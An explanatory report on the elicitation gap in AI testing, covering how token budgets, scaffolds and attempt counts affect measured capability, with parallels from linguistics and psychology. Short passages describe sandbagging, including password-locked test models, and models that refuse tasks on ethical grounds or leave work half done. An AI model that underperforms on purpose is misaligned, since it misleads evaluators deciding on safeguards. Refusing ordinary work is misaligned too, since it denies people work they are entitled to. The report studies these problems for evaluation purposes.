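# The Elicitation Gap: What AI Models Can Do and What Tests Under Limited Reasoning Budgets Show

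## What the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an AI model gets on a particular test and the best score it could get under better conditions, such as more room to reason, better tools or more attempts. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean whatever they do to bring out a model's best performance.

The gap can be large enough that a test with a small budget makes a model look much weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a set of hacking tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80% chance of solving tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word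 or part of one.) With a budget of 50 million tokens, the same model had an 80% chance of solving tasks from the same set that take an expert about 4 hours.

Those 40 minutes are the model's observed performance, the result of one test with its own limits and procedure. The model's capability is what it can do under stated favourable conditions, within a stated limit on cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also makes conditions part of its definition of capabilities, which covers what a human or an AI system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

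### Tokens, agents and runs

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, including the model's own output. A model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore use those steps when it reaches the answer. Developers train current models to write such steps at length. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and it can run to thousands of tokens before a ten-word answer.

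On its own, a model can only produce text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and feeds results back to it. The model and scaffold together make an agent. In each turn, the model reads everything so far and writes some reasoning and a command, then the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record. A run (many papers say "trajectory") is one attempt at a task from start to finish, including all the reasoning, tool use and revision.

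Because the model rereads its history at every turn, the token count grows much faster than the amount of new text. METR (2024), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted the whole prompt plus the newly written text at each step. By this count, an agent with a 50,000-token history uses another million tokens in its next 20 turns, even if it writes only a line or two in each, so a limit of a few million tokens allows less work than it might seem to.

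A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. AISI's hacking tasks are scored automatically, because the model has to submit a "flag", a hidden piece of text that it should only be able to get by breaking in. The simplest summary is the share of tasks solved. Another is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls below a set level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

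A horizon of 4 hours refers to the amount of human labour the model can replace (METR, 2026). People often misread it as the time the model works on its own, but models usually finish much faster than people do. METR also warns that the figures are imprecise. A careful statement of a horizon includes its conditions, which headlines tend to leave out. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

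### The limits that tests impose

Evaluators stop a run when it reaches a set limit on tokens, turns, clock time or cost. These units are hard to convert into one another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a limit of 250 turns on one software engineering benchmark came to as many as 16 million tokens, while a limit of 3.3 hours on another came to about 7.3 million. A slow or crowded server can also use up clock time while the model does nothing.

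Evaluators set limits partly because of cost. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs of each would cost about $5,000 for one model in one set-up, and evaluators usually want to compare several.

The other reason is to compare models from different years on the same test. AISI limits its time horizon series to 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. It also keeps the limit because the longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours, and without a limit the newest models solve so much of the set that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

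A token limit matters only if a larger budget would change the score, and for a while larger budgets made little difference. In METR's 2024 experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, success rates had leveled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, dates the change in hacking tasks to models released in November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test with a small budget and a single chance to answer to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

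### A definition

$S(m, b)$ is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves when the evaluator uses method $m$ and allows budget $b$ per task. The method is everything about the test except the size of the budget, including the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, any further training and the number of attempts. If there are five attempts, $b$ covers all five. The method also includes details that test reports often leave out. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 paper on evaluating reasoning models, gives as examples the rules for combining answers and for stopping, and any calls to a second model that checks the work.

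Suppose the original test used method $m_0$ and budget $b_0$. Then the elicitation gap is

$$G = \max_{m \in M,\ b \le B} S(m, b) \; - \; S(m_0, b_0)$$

where $M$ is a stated set of methods and $B$ is the largest budget under consideration. The maximum covers every budget up to $B$, and not just $B$ itself, because longer runs sometimes make a model do worse.

The gap $G$ is defined only once the set of methods $M$ and the budget $B$ are specified. Suppose a model with a plain scaffold solves 40 of a hypothetical benchmark's 100 tasks at 1 million tokens per task and 52 at 10 million. Its success curve, which plots the share of tasks solved against the budget, is still rising at 10 million. If $M$ contains only the plain scaffold and $B$ is 10 million, the gap for the test at 1 million tokens is 12 points. If $B$ is 50 million, these results show only that the gap is at least 12 points.

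If the evaluator now adds a debugger to the tools and the model solves 58 tasks at 10 million tokens, the gap at $B$ = 10 million becomes 18 points, because $M$ now includes the debugger. A colleague who had used the plain scaffold and 10 million tokens from the start, without thinking of the debugger, would have reported no gap, even though the model is the same in all of these cases.

The model failed 60 tasks at 1 million tokens. With the plain scaffold, 12 of them needed only a larger budget. The other 48 could be beyond the model, or they could need 30 million tokens or a debugger. The scores at 1 and 10 million tokens are not enough to tell which.

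Measured gaps vary in the same way. In 2024, METR was already using the term "elicitation gap" in work that held the budget at 500,000 tokens and varied the method. The raw GPT-4 model, fresh from its initial training, had a success rate of 5% in a simple scaffold. The released version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, among other things, reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR's most elaborate agent, which had more tools and a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step, reached 38%. Compared with that agent, the gap was 33 points for the raw model and 8 points for the released one. Both numbers are uncertain. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant, and METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so somewhat more effort might have narrowed the 33-point gap.

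The choice of $M$ and $B$ depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For misuse, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests considering the people who might attempt it, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computing they can pay for. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), $M$ has to include further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. METR's 2024 guidelines aim to measure the capabilities that someone could reach with a moderate amount of extra work. METR described its recommendations in them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and "moderate" leaves a lot to judgement.

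### Where a gap comes from

A model may score below its capability because its reasoning budget is too small, the prompt or tools are poor, it gets too few attempts, or it underperforms on purpose.

If the budget is too small, the run stops before the model has finished. Faults in prompts and tools take more forms. METR lists a bug that cuts off part of the task instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, a model that does half the work and suggests that somebody else complete it, and a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. METR calls such failures "spurious" because a bug fix or a little extra training removes them and they have little to do with underlying ability. They are easy to introduce by accident. In METR's experiments, two popular open-source agents of 2023, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's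 own very simple agent running the same model.

The number of attempts matters because a model's success on a hard task is partly luck. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of about 67%. The higher figure is a fair account of the model only if someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy when the task is breaking into a computer system, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but much harder when the model has given five different medical diagnoses.

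Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. A model might do it to avoid restrictions, or a developer with bad intentions might train it to. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study, researchers built models that hide an ability and had a separate team try to identify them. A password restores the full ability, which proves that the model had it all along. Outside an experiment there is no such password, and a model that underperforms on purpose with 2 million tokens may well still do so with 50 million.

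This report focuses mainly on budget because it has become a large source of error in tests of recent agents, and an evaluator can change it while leaving everything else alone. Its effect still depends on the rest of the setup. If the scaffold has cut off half the instructions, a larger budget will help very little, and the resulting flat success curve will look just like a lack of ability. McFadyen and colleagues likewise attribute their own flat curves to their procedure and note that another procedure could produce larger gains.

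### Errors in both directions

AI developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can lead them to deploy a model with too few. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might succeed in 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. An attacker isn't bound by the evaluator's limit and, at around $10 a run, could afford to exceed it without being rich. Even larger budgets become affordable as the price of tokens falls. Attackers can also improve their elicitation techniques, which, according to AISI, research has found can raise performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

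Tests can also overestimate what a model can do, though this error is less discussed. A model may have seen the benchmark's questions during training and so repeat a solution it could not have worked out. A bug in the scoring may also let wrong answers through. If 5 of the 12 extra tasks in the invented example came from such a bug, the true gap would be 7 points. Larger budgets can make this worse, because a longer run gives the model more chances to stumble on a flaw in the scoring. Overestimation might keep a useful model off the market or lead to safeguards against a threat that does not exist.

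Correcting for memorisation has its own risk, since an evaluator who wants a low score can always find reasons to exclude successes. Before anyone excludes a task, METR therefore asks for evidence of memorisation more specific than a surprisingly high score, such as long verbatim passages from a published solution.

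## Deciding what counts as a capability: competence and performance

Long before anyone tested language models, linguists argued about when a failure shows that someone lacks an ability and when it shows only that something kept them from using it. Researchers who test models have adopted the linguists' vocabulary and several of their disagreements.

### Knowing a language and using it

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Fluent English speakers still abandon sentences, change plan halfway and make slips. Chomsky's theory therefore describes an ideal speaker who is unaffected by memory limits and distractions. What real people say depends on their competence and on other factors, including limits of "memory, time, and access".

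A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language produce it, which is a matter of competence. It is acceptable if it sounds natural and people understand it at once, "without paper-and-pencil analysis", which is a matter of performance. The last of these sentences is grammatical but hardly acceptable:

- The lock failed.
- The lock the guard fitted failed.
- The lock the guard the thief bribed fitted failed.

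Most readers get lost in this sentence without the brackets: The lock [the guard [the thief bribed] fitted] failed. The inner brackets mark which guard is meant, and the outer brackets mark which lock. The rule that attaches a clause to "the lock" also attaches one to "the guard", and English has no rule against using it twice. Linguists call this pattern centre-embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another.

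The trouble comes from the word order. A reader meets three nouns before the first verb, has to remember all of them, and then has to match them with the verbs in reverse order. "The thief bribed the guard who fitted the lock that failed" describes the same events, but readers can follow it without writing anything down because each noun is soon followed by its verb.

Miller and Chomsky (1963) argue in *Finitary Models of Language Users* that no speaker can handle all the sentences that the rules of English allow, because every speaker has a finite memory. They compare this to arithmetic, where someone who knows the rules perfectly may still be unable to do many sums in their head.

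Miller and Chomsky then describe two devices. One stores the rules of arithmetic but has so little working space that it can do only some sums. A designer built the other to do only those same sums. No test can tell the devices apart as they stand, because they get the same sums right and wrong. But if someone adds memory, the device with the rules can do longer sums without further instruction, while the other needs a redesign. They conclude that only a device with the rules can be a model of a person, because people improve with memory aids.

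An evaluator who raises a token budget runs much the same experiment. Two models that both fail a task at 2 million tokens may look equally weak, but a budget of 50 million can show that only one of them failed for lack of tokens.

### Objections from linguistics

A critic can object that no observation could refute a claim about competence, because linguists can blame any failure by a speaker on memory or distraction. Collins (2023), in *Generative linguistics*, answers a related charge, that Chomsky discards inconvenient data and calls this a "Galilean style" of science. Galileo did ignore friction and air resistance to find the law of falling bodies, but he then brought them back to explain how real objects fall. Linguists may likewise set memory aside if they bring it back to explain what people actually say.

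The two devices also show how such a claim could fail. If memory is what holds readers back, pencil and paper should help. If a reader with unlimited paper and the brackets already drawn still couldn't say who bribed whom, it would be hard to keep blaming memory.

Another objection is that the limit is part of the knowledge itself. Some linguists hold that people learn embedding from the sentences they hear, which rarely nest deeply, so what they learn stops after a level or two. On this view, the sentence about the thief is not English. Collins replies that people can interpret such sentences once someone marks the clause boundaries, without learning anything new about English. He adds that a rule with a cap is the uncapped rule plus a cap that almost never comes into play, though this is better evidence that the uncapped rule is simpler than that people's minds use it. His best reply is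 probably that people also seldom hear long chains such as "the boy behind the girl behind the man behind the dog", yet follow them without trouble. If experience set the limit, they should struggle with these chains too.

Collins, however, doubts that memory is the obstacle. Drawing on work by Janet Fodor and colleagues, he suggests that the problem is rhythm. People take in a sentence in chunks, and centre-embedded sentences usually break into awkward ones. They are easier to understand when the chunks are natural and roughly equal, as in "The heavy old brass lock / the guard my uncle bribed fitted / keeps failing in wet weather". If this is right, people have the competence Miller and Chomsky credited them with, but the standard explanation was wrong about the obstacle for half a century. An evaluator can make the same mistake by correctly seeing that something held a model back, but paying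 for more tokens when the problem was the prompt.

Campbell (1998), in *Why Chomskyan Linguistics is Antipsychological*, argues against the idea that speakers know the linguist's rules. Newton's equations can describe the baseball pitcher Greg Maddux's sinkerball, but that doesn't mean Maddux knows the equations. Similarly, a grammar can correctly separate English sentences from non-sentences without being the grammar in English speakers' minds.

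This is a serious problem for Chomsky's theory but a much smaller one for testing. Campbell accepts as common sense that a person may have an ability and not show it under particular conditions, and evaluators need only this distinction. Someone who reports that a model can break into a server within 50 million tokens makes no claim about which rules its weights contain.

Campbell also points out that the line between competence and performance depends on the question being asked. A psychologist testing whether a 7-year-old can draw a certain kind of inference treats the child's memory for the premises as a nuisance, while a colleague studying memory treats the inference as one. Similarly, if a model loses track of its notes after six hours, that is beside the point in a test of whether it understands genetics. But keeping track is a large part of the ability to run a laboratory project for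 a month.

### From speakers to machines

Psychologists who compare infants or animals with adult humans have long had to distinguish a missing ability from one that is present but poorly shown. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should learn from these psychologists, and gives one example of each kind of failure.

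Infants expect unsupported objects to fall. When psychologists measured how long infants looked at small staged scenes, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Babies also drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall, but they have poor control of their hands, so this may not reflect what they know.

The other case is a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees raised among people never start to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing removed the obvious obstacle, his failure is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the ability. The case also shows that the distinction between competence and performance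 need not excuse every failure.

To compare machines with people fairly, Firestone proposes giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or fitting the task to each. For instance, many image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually say whatever they like, so a fair comparison might hold people to the same list.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without requiring a machine to "know" anything. Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard. They complain that AI researchers use the distinction almost entirely to doubt a model's successes, while taking its failures at face value. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent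 model fail.

A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test demands something extra. Millière and Rathkopf take their example from Hu and Frank, who tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They compared the probabilities a model gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and they also showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the better one. The models often did better when their probabilities were compared directly. The prompted version also requires a model to judge grammar explicitly and report the verdict as a number, which a fluent 4-year-old would struggle to do too.

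Such demands can also differ between the people and models being compared. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, a task close to the problem of the lock and the thief. However, the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

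Millière and Rathkopf call another obstacle a "test-time computational bottleneck", a limit on how much computing a model can do before it answers. A common example is a short limit on the chain of thought. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues is a clearer example because it writes no intermediate steps. It repeatedly refines an internal state before it produces a word, and the experimenter sets the number of rounds. In one test item, somebody makes lamps by putting glow sticks into mason jars, but has to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few rounds the model favours "jars" for the blank, and after more rounds it favours "glow sticks". The weights and the question stay the same, so the early mistake can't mean that the model was incapable of answering correctly.

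The last kind is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, can develop a general method while they still hold memorised answers from training. The memorised answers interfere with their results on new sums until further training removes them. More tokens at test time would probably not help such a network much.

It can be hard to say whether a demand is extra or part of the ability being tested, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves on by two places.) Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. Performance dropped, and they concluded that the models had no general ability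 to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

Millière and Rathkopf think that the counting could explain the drop. They treat a demand as extra if the failure comes from parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal successes. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply from outside, and they recommend looking inside the model. An evaluator without that access could supply a counting tool and keep the rest of the puzzle unchanged. A recovery in the score would favor the counting explanation, while a score that stayed low would favor Lewis and Mitchell's. In either case, the score without the tool is still the relevant one for anyone who plans to use the model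 without it.

### Succeeding for the wrong reasons

A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, much like a student who cheats on an exam, but without any intent to deceive. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give an example from child psychology. Somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the question is where he will look for it. A model that answers "blue" may have kept track of what Maxi believes, or it may have seen the puzzle and its answer in training. Changing the details helps to distinguish these explanations. If the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, and a model that still answers "blue" is probably repeating a pattern.

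van Duijn and colleagues also describe an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The cipher works in the same way in both cases, so a system that simply applied the rule would do about equally well. Later reasoning models score much higher, though likely sentences still give them an advantage.

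Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent without working as people do. They contrast a giant table of memorised sums with a general method of addition that no human would use. The table is useless for a sum that is not in it, but the method works on new sums, which they consider enough to count as competence.

In both the unlikely-cipher and shuffled-alphabet tests, a researcher changes the surface of a task and the score falls. The earlier success may have been shallow, or the new version may have added a demand, and the score alone cannot show which. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore want evidence beyond behaviour, about what information a model represents internally and whether altering that information changes its answers. Such evidence is scarce for plain language models and almost absent for agents. Gathering it also requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators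 often lack.

For some purposes, it hardly matters why a model succeeds. If a model has memorised a working attack on a piece of software, whoever runs that software is in danger, even though the success is weak evidence of how the model would do against other software.

### The guesser and the lock

If capability means what a system could do under favourable conditions, it matters how favourable those conditions can be. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes. A program that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of opening it within a million tries, and one that goes through the codes in order is certain to. Language models raise the same problem, because ordinary sampling gives almost every text at least a tiny chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, a model "can" write nearly any proof or program that fits into its output, so saying that it can no longer distinguishes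 good models from bad ones.

The obvious remedy is to require reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on what models gain from training by trial and error, takes this approach. It counts a task $q$ as within a model's capability only if

$$P(q) \ge \delta$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability of success within a limit on computation and $\delta$ is a threshold, so that "lucky guesses" do not count. A single guess at the lock has a one-in-a-million chance and falls below any reasonable threshold. But if an attempt means a run with a million guesses in it, the program that works through the codes in order succeeds every time. Agents make many tries within one run, so it isn't always obvious what a single attempt is. The right threshold also depends on the use. Nobody would want a surgeon who succeeds 5% of the time, while a burglar who gets into 5% of houses is doing rather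 well.

Limiting the time allowed is a more direct way to rule out guessing. At five seconds a guess, trying every code on a bicycle lock takes about 58 days, so a thief with eight hours can try 5,760 codes and has a 0.6% chance of opening it. But on an electronic lock that accepts a thousand guesses a second and has no lockout, a program can try every code in under 17 minutes. That program has the ability to open the lock, even though it is so simple, and a security tester who reported otherwise would be misleading the owner.

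Limiting the resources a system can use does not settle how much of its success is due to skill. Comparing it with blind search under the same limit helps. If a model opens the lock within 200 guesses because it has worked out that the owner uses birthdays, its success is clearly due to skill, since 200 random guesses would succeed only about 0.02% of the time.

Someone might also require that the system recognise its own success. This would not exclude the guesser, who knows a guess is right when the lock opens. It would exclude cases like the five medical diagnoses mentioned earlier, where a doctor has to pick out the right one and so shares the credit. A proof checker, or an evaluator with the answer key, has the same role as the doctor when it selects the best of a model's attempts. Whether this help is legitimate depends on whether the eventual user will have a checker too, so it seems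 better to treat recognition as one of the aids a test may allow than as part of the definition of capability.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from philosophical work on the word "can". They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that models are agents. The condition fits ordinary usage, in which a sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would play well if she tried. Similarly, a model can have a capability even if it refuses the task, misunderstands the required format or underperforms on purpose, like the models with a hidden password in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The condition is hard to apply in practice because an evaluator usually has no independent way to tell whether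 a model "tried".

The lock example shows that this account also needs a limit on resources, because whether the guesser would reliably succeed if it tried depends on how many guesses it gets. Harding and Sharadin can include this limit in the background conditions of a test, which they separate from the model. For them, the model is only the trained network, and everything around it is background, including hidden prompts and the procedure that picks each token. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once the model has a scaffold, so "the model cannot do this" and "the agent can" may both be true.

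A claim that a system can do something should state a success rate and a limit on the resources used, and the evaluator should have made a serious effort to elicit the system's best performance.

### What to write down before testing

Before the first run, an evaluator has to settle the task, the success rate, the permitted aids and the maximum cost.

The task includes the particular items and the rule for scoring them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. His results on Yuan vases are evidence of that ability only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. They also want test items to resemble real use, so a model meant to sort reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on many such reviews. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items, because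 a model may fail a single item through chance, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads its answer.

The success rate needs a unit, because succeeding in 80% of single runs is a much stricter standard than solving 80% of tasks at least once in five runs.

Permitted aids include tools, worked examples, notes, further training and anyone who tells the model that an answer is wrong. By choosing which aids to permit, the evaluator decides where to put Campbell's moving line. If the evaluator permits a calculator, the test no longer measures arithmetic. The maximum cost, like the budget in the definition of the gap, covers all attempts together and should include any second model that checks the work.

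For a hacking test, the note might read as follows. The agent must retrieve a hidden file from each of 40 servers set up like those of small companies. It counts as capable if it succeeds in at least 80% of single runs. It may use a terminal, a debugger and its own notes, and nobody tells it whether a file is the right one. Each run may use up to 50 million tokens.

The date on the note matters because, once the results are in, an evaluator who hoped for a high score can blame each failure on an extra demand, and one who hoped for a low score can dismiss successes as memorised. If the agent in this example succeeds in 30% of runs, it lacks the capability by the note's 80% standard. A colleague worried about attackers willing to retry many times, who had set the standard at 5%, would conclude from the same runs that the agent has the capability.

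## What time limits do to people, and how test designers allow for it

A time limit can stop a student partway through work that would have led to the right answer, just as a token limit can stop a model. Psychologists have measured how time pressure affects people for more than a century, and exam designers have developed ways to check whether a time limit has distorted the scores.

### Trading accuracy for speed

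In 1911, the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked them to press a button for the longer one. Their accuracy varied systematically with how long they took to answer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, calls this the first demonstration that the accuracy of a choice is related to the time spent on it. The same individual usually makes more mistakes when answering faster, and researchers have since found this trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

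This makes ordinary test scores ambiguous. Most experimenters ask people to be both fast and accurate, which is contradictory. Each person settles on their own compromise, so one of two equally able people may look faster and the other more accurate. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* therefore warns against using speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

The remedy is to test people at several speeds and plot accuracy against speed. Fitts changed people's speed with a points system. To encourage speed, he deducted half a point for a correct but slow answer and a tenth of a point for a fast mistake. To encourage accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. Other experimenters set deadlines, or require an immediate answer when an unpredictable signal comes. People can adjust their pace to a deadline they know about, but a signal interrupts their thinking. When Dambacher and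 Hübner tried both methods on the same people, the curves were surprisingly similar, though accuracy was somewhat lower with the signal.

An experiment by Heitz and Engle shows that a test with only one deadline can find a clear difference between two groups or none at all, depending on the deadline chosen. They compared people with high and low working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Participants had to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were close to guessing at the fastest responses and about equally accurate at the slowest, but in between, accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group.

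### The drift-diffusion model

The usual explanation for the trade-off is that people collect noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model puts this into mathematics. Let $y$ be the evidence collected so far, positive when it favours the correct answer. It starts at 0 and changes in each short interval $dt$ by

$$dy = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

where $v$ is the drift rate (how fast evidence for the correct answer builds up on average), $dW$ is random noise and $s$ is the strength of that noise. The person gives the correct answer if $y$ reaches a boundary at $+a$ and the wrong one if it reaches $-a$. *Duration discrimination* interprets the distance between the boundaries as caution, because it sets how much evidence a person wants before deciding. More distant boundaries give the noise time to average out.

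The probability of a correct answer, $P$, and the mean decision time, $T$, are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

The second formula follows from the first. Evidence grows by $v$ per unit of time, so at the moment of decision it averages $vT$. It is then either $+a$, with probability $P$, or $-a$, with probability $1-P$, so its average is also $(2P-1)a$. Setting the two averages equal gives $T = (2P-1)a/v$, and $2P-1$ equals the tanh term. The total response time also includes the time needed to see the question and press the button.

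With $s = 1$, four imaginary people might do as follows:

| Drift rate $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 5.43 |

The top two rows could also describe one person, first hurrying and then taking care, because the ability parameter, the drift rate $v$, is the same in both and only the caution differs. Someone with half that drift rate needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy. But a test that counts only correct answers would rank the patient person in the bottom row well above the hasty person in the top row, who takes in evidence twice as fast.

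In this simple version, anyone with a positive drift rate can get as close to 100% as they like by waiting, but many real curves level off lower. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* describes a common extension that lets the drift rate vary between trials, which offers one reason for a ceiling. Suppose $v$ is 1 on 80% of questions and $-1$ on the other 20%, where the evidence is misleading and extra time makes a wrong answer more likely. A boundary of 0.5 then gives 64% correct and a boundary of 1.5 gives 77%, but no boundary gives more than 80%.

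Under a rival theory, people pressed for time mix instant guesses with full-length attempts, so their average accuracy rises smoothly with time even though accuracy doesn't build gradually within any single attempt. In 1973, Reed tested this by letting people answer only on a signal, which ruled out fast guesses. Accuracy still rose with time, so guessing couldn't fully explain the rise. Heitz reports that models of gradual evidence collection have become the dominant account. Psychologists mostly fit these models to quick choices between two options, so there is little reason to expect the formulas to predict how long a student needs for an essay.

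### Speeded tests and how to detect them

In a pure speed test, the questions are so easy that everyone would eventually get them all right, and the score is the number a person answers in time. A pure power test has harder questions and no time limit. Most exams fall in between. They are meant to measure knowledge, but they have a time limit because rooms and invigilators cost money. Test designers call an exam "speeded" to the extent that its scores depend on how fast people work.

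A time limit can lower every candidate's score while leaving their ranking almost unchanged. Early testers saw the stable ranking and thought that limits did little harm. In 1923, Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people a US Army mental test. Each person worked with a black pencil for the standard time, a blue one for the same time again, and a red one for as long as they liked. The black-pencil scores correlated at 0.945 with the final ones. Daniel Jurich, in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), recounts Davidson and Carroll's 1945 objection that the final scores include the black-pencil answers, so the two are bound to be correlated. The correlation would also be perfect if extra time doubled everyone's score, though the short test would then have understated every candidate by half. This matters to an evaluator who needs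 to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because that depends on the model's score rather than its rank.

Later designers counted the questions that people had not reached. In 1971, Stafford proposed an index that divides the number of unreached questions by the number not answered correctly. If a class gets 70 questions wrong and leaves another 30 blank at the end, the index is 0.30. Swineford's rule of thumb, which became more popular, treats a test as unspeeded if everyone reaches at least 75% of the questions and at least 80% of people reach all of them. Swineford admitted that these figures were arbitrary, but test manuals were still using them half a century later.

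Neither method works when students guess. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a sensible student guesses at the remaining questions before time runs out. If the class guesses at its 30 blanks, with four options each, it will get about seven or eight right, and Stafford's index will fall to zero even though the time limit hasn't changed.

Computers made such guesses visible by recording the time spent on each question. In 1995, Schnipke studied 7,218 people taking two sections of the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. The sections were essentially unspeeded by Swineford's rule. But on a few questions, as many as 20% of people answered too quickly to have considered the question properly, and these answers were right about as often as random picks.

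Some people hurry without guessing, which is harder to spot. Harik and colleagues randomly assigned people to test sections with different numbers of questions. Those with longer sections did worse even on the early questions, apparently because they had sped up from the start. Leaving the last questions out of the score wouldn't correct for this.

The most direct way to check the effect of a time limit is to give the same test to two equivalent groups with different limits. Holmes (2025), in *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, a report for the English exam regulator Ofqual, notes that this is expensive and that people may not try very hard in a trial that doesn't count. Clauser and colleagues avoided the second problem by using the US medical licensing exam, in which one of the nine simulated patient cases did not count towards the score. They allowed 15, 20 or 25 minutes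 for that case. For most cases, 20 minutes gave much the same scores as 25, but 15 minutes made a large difference.

### Estimating speed and ability separately

Once a computer has recorded both answers and response times, a statistician can use them to estimate two separate quantities for each person. The most popular method is van der Linden's hierarchical model. In a simple version,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-b_i)}}, \qquad \ln t_{pi} = \beta_i - \tau_p + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

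Here $\theta_p$ is the ability of person $p$, and $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. In the second equation, $t_{pi}$ is the time the person takes on the question, $\beta_i$ is how much time the question requires, $\tau_p$ is the person's speed and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is random variation. A second level of the model describes how ability and speed vary together across people. If they are related, response times help to estimate ability.

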